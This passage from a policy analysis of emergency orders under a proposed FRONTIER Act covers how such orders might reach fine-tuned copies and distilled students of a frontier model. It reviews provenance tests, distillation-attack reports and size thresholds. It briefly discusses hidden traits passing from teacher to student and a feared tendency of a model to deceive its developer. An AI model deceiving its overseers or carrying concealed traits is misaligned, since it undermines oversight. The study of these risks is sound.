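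So a threshold that covers DeepSeek's student would also cover Birch's model, whether drafters measure the overall share or the number of tokens. Measuring the share within each stage of training would work better, because DeepSeek's new examples supplied essentially all the material for the final stage, while Heron's answers were scattered thinly through Birch's web text. The definition could also require that the developer knew, or had good reason to know, where the material came from.

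### A small, harmless student

After the order, Alder trains a student model with 1 billion weights to sort customer emails by topic, using only Heron's answers as training data. The student can't write a working exploit, but the default covers it because the clause applies to "any model", with no minimum size or capability.

Alder could apply to have the order lifted for the email sorter. The Secretary would have to decide within 14 days, and would have to lift that part of the order if the sorter posed no imminent catastrophic risk. Losing an email sorter for two weeks is tolerable, but losing a student that runs a hospital's appointment system for that long could be much worse. The hospital would also depend on Alder to apply, because only the developer under the order can.

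A student that seems harmless may also have picked up a hidden trait from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same original model came to prefer owls after being trained on those numbers, although they never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. If officials fear that Heron has a hidden tendency to deceive its developer, they would want to check any students that Alder built from the same original model as Heron, even students with very limited abilities.

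### Rules in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which was vetoed, dealt only with copies. Its final text defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy with changes other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy would have become a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that training would have counted as its developer.

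The drafters' rule for smaller fine-tuning runs was confusing. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. If that phrase refers to the cost of the actual run, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that, since most fine-tuning is cheap.

The California Legislature also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the covered model and all derivatives under their control. Alder would have had to stop its own fine-tuned versions of Heron, but not copies that others had downloaded. Distilled models that shared no weights with Heron were outside the definition.

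The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did cover distillation. It applied to a smaller model trained on a larger frontier model, or on that model's outputs, if the two had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and the smaller one cost more than $5 million in compute. Alder's email sorter would have met neither condition. The March 2026 amendments that Maldonado describes removed this provision. A model distilled from Heron can now match its capabilities and stay outside New York's law if the distilled model's own training used less than 10^26 operations.

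The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover when a company that modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider, not which modified models a suspension order should reach. As a rough guide, the company takes on these duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that would be more than 10^26 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, it instead uses a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

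Suppose Birch fine-tunes Heron with 5 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million. SB 1047 would have treated the fine-tuned model as a new covered model and Birch as its developer. Birch wouldn't become the provider under the EU guideline, because the fine-tuning used only a sixth as much compute as Heron's training. An order against Heron under the FRONTIER Act would cover the fine-tuned model as a modified model.

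The EU rule makes sense for paperwork, since a bank that adds a few documents to Heron shouldn't have to describe how Alder trained it. But the rule would be a poor limit on a suspension, because fine-tuning on ten examples can remove a model's safety training, and an extra 10^26 operations of training would probably make Heron more capable.

The broad definition in President Biden's rescinded 2023 order, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, covered models that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. Under that definition, officials could judge Heron by what it could do after easy fine-tuning, without waiting for someone to release the modified version. This would help them decide whether to suspend Heron, but they would still need a rule for modified versions that already exist.

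### Three attempts to define similar drugs

US drug law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists banned and restricted drugs individually. Chemists can alter a listed molecule slightly and get an unlisted one with much the same effect. Fentanyl, for example, includes a side group with a chain of three carbon atoms. Shortening the chain to two produces acetylfentanyl, and lengthening it to four produces butyrylfentanyl, both of which are also opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned them by separate orders, the first in 2015 and the second in 2016.

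Congress had tried a general standard in 1986. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act treats an unlisted substance as a banned drug if sellers intend it for human consumption and it is "substantially similar" to a drug in one of the two strictest categories. Most courts require similarity in both chemical structure and effect, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure either. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to alpha-ethyltryptamine, a psychedelic, after experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to that of a listed drug.

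The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). McFadden had supplied a video store with synthetic stimulants known as bath salts. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show that he knew the law treated it as one, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. To McFadden's argument that the Act was too vague, the Court replied that a knowledge requirement reduces that problem.

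The FRONTIER Act has comparable protection only in its criminal provision, which punishes willful violations with up to ten years in prison. Alder could owe the bill's daily civil penalty even if it honestly believed that Heron had not contributed "in substantial part" to a student.

In 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl variants, and Congress made the ban permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. The law covers substances not individually listed that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, so a chemist can apply the definition from the structure alone. One of the five is replacing the three-carbon side group with another of the same chemical type, so the definition would have covered acetylfentanyl and butyrylfentanyl before anyone sold them.

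In exchange for that certainty, the ban covers molecules regardless of their effect. Opponents pointed out that some may have no effect and that others might work as overdose antidotes. Congress made research on the class easier but did not require proof that each substance was harmful. The definition also could not stop suppliers from switching to a different family of drugs. Nitazenes, opioids with an unrelated structure, began appearing in the American drug supply around 2019.

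The FRONTIER Act's clause on modified models resembles the fentanyl ban because it lists operations regardless of their effect. The clause on derived models is closer to the 1986 Act because it relies on a vague word, but it omits that Act's requirement of a similar effect, which excluded harmless substances. Drug laws are also easier to enforce, since a chemist can determine a molecule's structure from a sample. A student model's weights contain no list of the models used to train it, so an order would depend heavily on training records.

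### A broad rule for copies and a narrower one for students

The case for covering every modified copy is strong. These copies start with nearly everything Heron can do, and small changes can make them more dangerous. If the order set a threshold based on the amount of change, Alder could modify copies to fall outside it. Alder can also list its own modified versions from its records.

An order that reaches modified copies would mainly burden customers with specialized versions. A hospital, for example, may run a fine-tuned copy of Heron on its own locked computers, where no criminal can reach it. The bill allows the Secretary to exempt particular users or purposes, or models with specified safeguards, so an order could leave that copy running without narrowing the definition for everyone else.

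If Alder fine-tunes Heron to remove the ability that alarmed officials, the repaired version is still a modified model, so the default covers it. An order against development might also prohibit the repair itself. The Secretary should therefore expressly permit repair work and state which tests the repaired version must pass. The bill already requires an order to state the criteria for lifting it and to describe any corrective action that could end the danger.

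For students, descent is much weaker evidence of danger, because a student may match its teacher or be able to do little more than sort emails. An order could cover a student if the named model, or any modified version of it, supplied most of the material for at least one stage of the student's training, and the student also has the dangerous ability. New York's original definition combined descent and capability in a similar way. Until a student has been tested, officials could presume that it has the ability if it is large enough, and let its developer prove otherwise.

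The date of service should matter less for Alder than for other companies. Alder knows which models it distilled from Heron, so an order could cover all of them, including Wren, if Congress gave the Secretary power over students below the compute threshold. Independent companies that trained students before the order had no warning, so a later date would be fairer for them.

Some student models will belong to people Alder has never dealt with. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a proposal to counter campaigns by China and other adversaries to copy American frontier models through distillation. A definition based on descent could include those students, but the July bill binds outsiders only if they knowingly act together with the developer or its affiliates or successors. Alder should have to disclose the unauthorized students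 it discovers, but should not be liable for failing to turn them off.

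## Can a regulator prove that one model descends from another?

An order that covers modified copies and students of Heron is only useful if officials can recognize them. Alder can use its records to list the ones it made. But suppose Birch sells a model called Lark that behaves suspiciously like Heron, and says it trained Lark from scratch. Officials could compare the two models' weights, internal representations or outputs, or check Lark for a mark that Alder had planted in Heron. What they can prove depends on how much access they have and how Birch made Lark.

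### Comparing the weights

Copied weights leave the strongest evidence. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so if Birch trained Lark that way, Lark's initial weights were unrelated to Heron's. If Birch started from Heron's weights instead, many similarities remain even after long further training.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. A unit is the set of weights that produces one intermediate value. Random starting weights put the units in no particular order, so if the models are unrelated, Heron's first unit is no more likely to resemble Lark's first unit than its fiftieth. Testers find the closest match in Lark for each of Heron's units and check whether the matches fall in the same order. In a layer with only ten units, unrelated models would match in perfect order once in 10! = 3,628,800 cases.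 Real layers have thousands of units, and testers combine the results from dozens of layers into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

The researchers tried their tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. In 69 pairs, one model came from the other or both had a common ancestor. The tests identified all 69, and the matching test gave each a p-value below 10^-300. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta used for Llama 2.

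Reordering a model's units would defeat this basic test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. In many modern models, two sets of weights feed each unit, and the model keeps working only if both sets are reordered the same way. Testers match one model's units to the other's twice, using a different set of weights each time. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, even if the units have been reordered. The 141 unrelated pairs produced scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be for unrelated models, while every related pair scored almost zero. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. They could also identify which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

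Similar training data doesn't seem to cause false alarms. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, none of their tests found a clear relationship.

These tests need both models' weights, and they don't distinguish a model's child from its sibling. If Birch had built Lark from Heron's licensed base model, Lark would match Heron closely, even though an order naming only the finished Heron wouldn't cover Lark. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to separate such cases by comparing finer patterns in the weights. A match also wouldn't show whether Birch had later merged 5 percent of Heron into Plover, its earlier model, because Plover already shares a base with Heron. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a way to work out what a merged model was made from by sampling its weights.

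### Comparing internal representations

Testers can also give both models the same text and compare the intermediate values the models compute. They need to run both models on machines where they can read those values, but they don't need to publish or keep the weights.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tracks how a model's internal values change from layer to layer. Derived models stay close to their source's path, while other model families follow different ones. The paper says that any test of descent should still find a derived model similar to its source after someone modifies it, and should find unrelated models different even if they share an architecture.

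*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the direction in which the values shift when a model refuses a request. Officials would want this method tested on copies that someone has trained not to refuse, since those copies would worry them most.

### Comparing outputs

If officials can only send prompts to Lark, as any customer can, they have to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses short random prompts that have no obvious next word and records how often two models produce the same next word.

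Suppose Lark and Heron agree on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40 percent. That means little by itself, so testers also compare Lark with control models that are clearly not its ancestors. If the closest control agrees with Lark on 35 percent, the gap between the two rates, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.40 − 0.35)/√(2 × 0.375 × 0.625/3,000) = 4

where 0.375 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 30,000 tests. Lark has to pass this comparison against every control, under a stricter standard that allows for the number of comparisons.

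Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they reported were real. More prompts revealed faint relationships but also coincidental similarities. The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls in the more varied of their two collections, over 90 percent of the reported relationships were wrong.

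They did not test developers who know the method and deliberately hide a model's origins, the case a regulator would worry about. Newer work tries to make output tests more consistent. *Stemma* (2026) looks for broader patterns in a model's decisions, because individual responses can change with the prompt or the product. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) lists likely relatives instead of naming a single parent, with a chosen level of confidence that the list is complete.

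### Marks planted in advance

Before releasing Heron, Alder could make it easier to trace, for example by fine-tuning it to give a particular answer to a secret string of characters. If Lark gives the same answer to that string, it very probably came from Heron.

A text watermark can also provide evidence of descent. Before Heron writes each token, the software running it uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as preferred, then chooses preferred tokens slightly more often. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 preferred ones, give or take 16, so 600 would be strong evidence of the watermark. A student model trained on enough marked text may also choose preferred tokens more often.

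Planted marks can't help with models developers have already released without them, and they may slightly reduce a model's quality. Further training can also weaken or remove them. Text watermarks are a poor fit for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls how it chooses tokens. Still, a statute could require marks in new frontier models, which would help regulators prove descent under later orders.

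The table is a rough guide to what each kind of evidence survives. The entries on merging have the least testing behind them.

| Evidence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Merging | Reordered weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, with the second test | No |
| Internal representations | Usually | Usually | Often | Usually | Rarely |
| Outputs | Usually | If light | If the share is large | Yes | Sometimes |
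| Planted marks | Sometimes | If light | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 centered on a similarity score that had no proper baseline. On June 30, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. On July 4, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that the paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

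HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights (the ones that relate each word to earlier words) varied in each layer of each model. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also pointed to a 2024 Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, it acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found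 an archived copy.

Critics of the method objected that it also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected of being related. A correlation of 0.927 does not prove descent by itself, because two unrelated profiles can correlate strongly if both rise from the first layer to the last. For example, the numbers from 1 to 48, one for each layer of Qwen-2.5 14B, have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares. HonestAGI needed to show how often independently trained models score above 0.9. The shuffling in Zhu and colleagues' test provides that kind of baseline.

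The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights. A regulator could have investigated further without Huawei's help, because both companies had published their weights. If Pangu had been available only through an API, officials would have needed the power to inspect it.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

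A student model may share none of its teacher's weights, and Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. The regulator is then left with a resemblance in behavior, which can have innocent causes. Birch may have trained Lark on web pages that happen to contain Heron's answers, or on a public dataset that someone else made with Heron. Lark and Heron may also both have learned from a third model.

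Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that comparing a suspect directly with possible teachers was unreliable, partly because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict. They compared the suspect with an earlier version of itself instead. The score for a teacher's answer is

score = L(earlier version) − L(suspect)

where L is the average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. Suppose the previous version of Lark typically gives 20 percent to each token in Heron's answers and the new version gives 30 percent. The score is then ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the answers of other possible teachers score only 0.1, Heron is the most likely teacher. Testers need those probabilities from Birch, as well as a suitable earlier version of Lark.

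To test this, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19, and in a separate trial it worked after a student had seen just 32 examples. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers, so outsiders would struggle to run this test, but a regulator could order Alder to supply Heron's full reasoning.

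Choosing among possible teachers is also easier than deciding whether a model had one at all. To decide that, the researchers set a threshold using some models and applied it to others. When the teacher had not been used to set the threshold, they were right in 46 of 76 cases, compared with about 38 expected from guessing. They also wrongly named a teacher in 5 of the 19 trials that tested for false accusations. When the teacher had been used to set the threshold and only the students were new, they were right in 63 of 76 cases and made no false accusations.

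The team then examined models of unknown origin. Alibaba's QwQ-32B seemed to have learned from R1, and R1 showed possible signs of learning from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ. The researchers call these results preliminary because so many models have learned from one another. A court would want someone else to repeat the analysis, because one of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

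In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher model. They train some practice models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect resembles. They detected every distilled suspect while accepting a 2 percent risk of a false alarm, but they used one teacher with 7 billion weights and suspects with 3 billion. Training enough practice models to test a frontier-size suspect could be very expensive.

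### What access logs and training records add

Developers have mostly relied on access logs to detect distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave few details. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of coordinated distillation campaigns, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts.

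The most detailed published account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, payment methods, request timing and other account data, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

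In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

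NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also released that month, names six companies and the American models they allegedly used. It alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5. If Lutnick's June order had covered models distilled from Fable 5, officials would have had to decide whether the evidence for this was good enough to include Kimi K3.

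The advisory is less precise than an order would need to be. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both teacher models came out months after the original R1. They could have contributed only to later versions, which the advisory doesn't distinguish from the original.

Logs show who asked for the answers, but not what they did with them. Alibaba's staff might have used some of Claude's answers for testing or ordinary programming. Logs can also miss answers that reach a developer indirectly. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes purchases of other people's conversations as especially hard to detect. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies, according to WDEZ. That traffic would look more like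 normal use than a flood of near-identical prompts would.

Training records could fill this gap. If Birch kept a list of the datasets it used at each stage, with a hash of every file, inspectors could search those datasets for answers that Alder had sent to suspicious accounts. Without those records, testers could check whether Lark predicts the answers in Alder's logs more accurately than similar answers that Heron wrote but Alder never sent. A clear difference would be much better evidence than a general resemblance to Heron, although researchers often struggle to show that a large model was trained on a particular text.

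Officials can demand records from American companies but would have much less success with a developer in China. They should also ask Alder for the raw logs, not just its conclusions, because Alder would benefit if a competitor had to withdraw its model.

### Most of the flagged models could be innocent

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false accusations when true descendants are rare. Suppose officials screen 10,000 models, of which 50 descend from Heron. The test detects 95 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

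| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other models | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

Only about 47 of the 147 flagged models, or 32 percent, are descendants. An order covering every flagged model would wrongly stop about 100 models. With the 2 percent false-alarm rate that Chen and Du accepted, it would wrongly stop 199. For 95 percent of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 4,000 unrelated models.

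This is also why Nikolić and colleagues' figure of 90 to 95 percent wouldn't apply to a search like this one. In their larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, so most models had a parent to find.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would narrow the 147 flagged models to about 45 descendants and one non-descendant. But two output tests might both mistake the same medical model for a descendant because it was trained on the same textbooks as one of Heron's medical versions. Comparing weights would be a much better second test for suspected copies because a coincidental match is very unlikely. For suspected students, officials would need logs or training records.

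Officials could also use logs to shorten the list of models before testing. If 200 models remained, 40 of them true descendants, the original test would flag 38 of the descendants and one or two of the other 160 models.

### Who should have to prove what?

Birch knows how it made Lark, and officials don't. That is a good reason to make Birch produce evidence, but not to make it prove its innocence whenever a competitor complains. A small developer may have poor records, and no developer can show that its training set's web text includes nothing from Heron.

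Officials should therefore have to present evidence first. A flag from a broad search wouldn't be enough, because in the example above it is wrong two times out of three. But it could justify a demand for Lark's weights, which an independent laboratory could examine without giving them to Alder. If Birch refused, officials could reasonably presume that Lark was a copy. If the weights matched, Birch would have to explain why, for example by showing that both models came from the same licensed base.

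Officials should need at least two kinds of evidence that a model is a student, such as access logs and a test of the model's behavior. Birch could then answer with its training records. A law that required large developers to keep such records would make this fair, since Birch would know in advance what it might have to show.

The rules also have to settle whether Lark keeps running during the dispute. A weight match is strong enough evidence to justify stopping it at once. Evidence that a model is a student is weaker, so officials should let an alleged student run while they investigate, unless tests show that it is dangerous.

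## Should an order be aimed at developers instead of models?

Tracing a model's descent matters less if an order covers a whole company. Nobody would have to prove that one of Alder's models came from Heron, because the order would apply to everything Alder develops.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on advanced AI should mainly cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They count only five to ten such firms in the United States. These companies and their budgets change far more slowly than their models, so legislators without technical training can keep track of them. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model has become a new one.

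A danger can also come from several models together. Suppose Alder has a strong AI agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could query the weaker model for that information, and testing each model separately would miss this. Other dangers don't come from a model at all. For example, a careless company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method.

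Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because a mistake in one part of it can make a safe product elsewhere risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products because nothing a manufacturer does after shipping a pill makes it more dangerous. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends every day on the developer's filters, monitoring and security.

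Their paper is about continuing duties, such as disclosure and risk management. It doesn't propose shutting a company down, which would be a much harsher use of the same definition.

### What a company-wide order would stop

Suppose Alder also sells a small model that writes subtitles and another that filters spam, and only Heron can break into hospital networks. An order that stopped Alder from offering any AI would stop the subtitles and the spam filter too, while a copy of Heron on another company's servers might keep running. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have removed that option.

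A company's size is also a weak guide to what any one of its models can do. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that training compute is strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type. That correlation has weakened as developers find other ways to improve their models, but compute is still a better guide than a company's total budget, which is the same for Heron and the spam filter.

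A company-wide order makes more sense when the danger comes from the company's conduct. If thieves have broken into Alder's network, every set of weights stored there is at risk. If Alder has hidden a dangerous model from officials, they have little reason to trust its list of other models. Even then, officials could restrict particular acts across the company without turning off every product. An order could stop Alder from offering Heron and forbid it to start any training run above 10^25 operations, while the subtitles and spam filter stayed on.

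The FRONTIER Act would make it difficult to aim an order at a developer, because the Secretary has to tie each order to the risk from particular models. Poor security at Alder would not by itself justify an order stopping all its future training.

### Size thresholds

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The higher tiers depend on the combined revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, which is recalculated on the first day of each month.

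| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

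The Secretary could issue an emergency order against a developer in any tier, but a developer's size would affect how officials learn of a danger. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, a very large developer would have to hire an organization to assess it, and that organization would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller developers wouldn't have to hire an assessor.

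California's SB 53 has a simpler test. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework.

A revenue test is easy to apply, but it misses a well-funded laboratory without revenue. Suppose investors give a new company called Cedar $3 billion. Over three years it spends $2.4 billion on AI development, including $1.2 billion in the last year, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model only for its own research and has no revenue. Cedar is not a large developer under California law, or under the FRONTIER Act, because that bill requires both revenue and spending. It is still a frontier developer, so the Secretary could suspend its model.

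This case is plausible. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product.

An earlier federal draft would have exempted Cedar completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, required more than $50 million in revenue even for the basic category of frontier developer. The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue minimum creates a similar but more serious gap, because it would exempt Cedar from shutdown orders.

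Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition is based only on spending. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so it would include Cedar. Congress could also keep both of the FRONTIER Act's tests but make either one sufficient.

Spending is harder to verify than revenue, because a company has some choice about what to call research and when to record a cost. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by counting AI spending regardless of how the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. Alder might also try to split its research between two companies that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts can already disregard such arrangements, using tools such as banking law's tests of common control. They expect a sham split to be obvious because there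 are so few companies at the frontier.

The definition of "affiliate" then has to be right, and the one in the July text has a gap. It covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, but only "through an intermediary". A subsidiary that Alder owns directly has no intermediary, so on a literal reading it isn't an affiliate. Standard definitions cover both direct and indirect control, and a court might assume that Congress meant the same. Adding "directly or" would remove the doubt.

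No size threshold works well if dangerous models become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest companies may not be enough once models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon. They have no good answer for that case, apart from investing heavily in defenses.

### Who would have to obey an emergency order?

An order can identify the right model without binding the person running it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of either (those who take over their business or rights). It would also bind anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and acts in concert with one of them in the restricted activity. Federal court injunctions bind outsiders in much the same way.

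Suppose that a week after receiving an order, Alder moves Heron and its engineers into a new company, Alder Labs, and gives the new company's shares to Alder's shareholders. The order still binds Alder Labs. If the same people control both companies, Alder Labs is probably an affiliate. If nobody holds enough shares to control either one, it is still a successor to the Heron business.

The result is less clear if Alder created the new company before the order. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Alder trained Heron, but only Alder Labs has it now. Officials could serve Alder and treat Alder Labs as its successor, but they would need a finding that Alder's own development or use of Heron is dangerous. Congress could avoid this dispute by extending the definition to anyone who acquires the rights to a frontier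 model.

Timing also matters when a developer sells weights. If Alder sells Birch a copy of Heron after an order against deployment, the sale violates the order, because deployment includes making a model available to others for use or copying. Birch would also be bound if it knew about the order. But suppose Birch bought its copy in May, before the order, under an ordinary license and runs it on its own servers. Birch has permission to use the weights but hasn't taken over Alder's rights, so it probably isn't an assign. If Alder still sends updates and helps Birch run the model, officials could argue that they are acting in concert. If they have had no contact since the sale, Birch could probably keep using Heron.

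A cloud company that resells access to Heron and shares the revenue with Alder is an easier case. If it kept selling access after learning of the order, it would be acting in concert with Alder and would face the same daily penalties. The bill's publication requirement covers only final orders, so a provisional order could lapse before the reseller heard of it. Officials should therefore send copies to the main resellers on the day they serve Alder.

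Now suppose Alder had published Heron's weights, and a small accounting firm downloaded them in April. The firm has never dealt with Alder and runs Heron on a computer in its office. The order covers the firm's copy of Heron but doesn't bind the firm. That's true even if the owner has read the order, because reading it doesn't amount to acting in concert with Alder. If the firm fine-tunes Heron, the order covers the modified model too, but still doesn't bind the firm.

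Courts have long held that an injunction cannot bind everyone. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a federal appeals court refused to punish a man who infringed a patent on his own, although his former employer was under an injunction. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court cannot "enjoin the world at large". Congress could ban everyone from possessing a model, but officials would then have to find thousands of copies on private computers. Binding the websites and cloud companies that distribute the model would be more effective.

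### The TikTok and DeepSeek definitions

Congress used that method against TikTok in 2024. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act forbids app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update a covered application in the United States. It doesn't penalize people who already have the app on their phones.

The Act defines a "foreign adversary controlled application" in two ways. The first names ByteDance and TikTok, and covers applications operated directly or indirectly by either company, its foreign-controlled subsidiaries or successors, or entities they own or control. The second lets the president add certain large social media companies under foreign adversary control, after public notice and a report to Congress. The Act could therefore cover TikTok immediately, while the president must give a reason before adding another company.

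Naming the owner prevented ByteDance from relaunching TikTok under a new name, but it also extended the ban well beyond TikTok. When the ban took effect in January 2025, the video editor CapCut also went offline, and so did *Marvel Snap*, a card game that few members of Congress had been worried about. An American studio made the game, and a ByteDance subsidiary published it.

The Act's definition depends on who controls an app, so an app can stop being covered without any change to its code. The Act counts a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it. In January 2026, much of TikTok's American operation moved to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. A change of owner is a sensible remedy if the fear is Chinese control, but it would not reduce the danger from a model that can break into hospital networks, because the model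 could still do so under its new owner.

The word "successor" can refer to a product as well as a company. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill in Congress, would cover DeepSeek's application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. The bill would still cover the app if DeepSeek renamed it.

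But DeepSeek had published R1's weights. Microsoft soon offered the model through its own cloud service, and the American company Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776. Neither was a successor service from High-Flyer, so the definition didn't cover them. This made little difference if officials were worried about government data going to China, since a copy on an American server needn't send any there. If they feared something hidden in the weights, though, the copies could carry the same risk.

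A 2025 Kansas law is broader. It names DeepSeek's models and other AI models under the control of a "country of concern", so it probably covers a copy of R1 running entirely on a state employee's laptop.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

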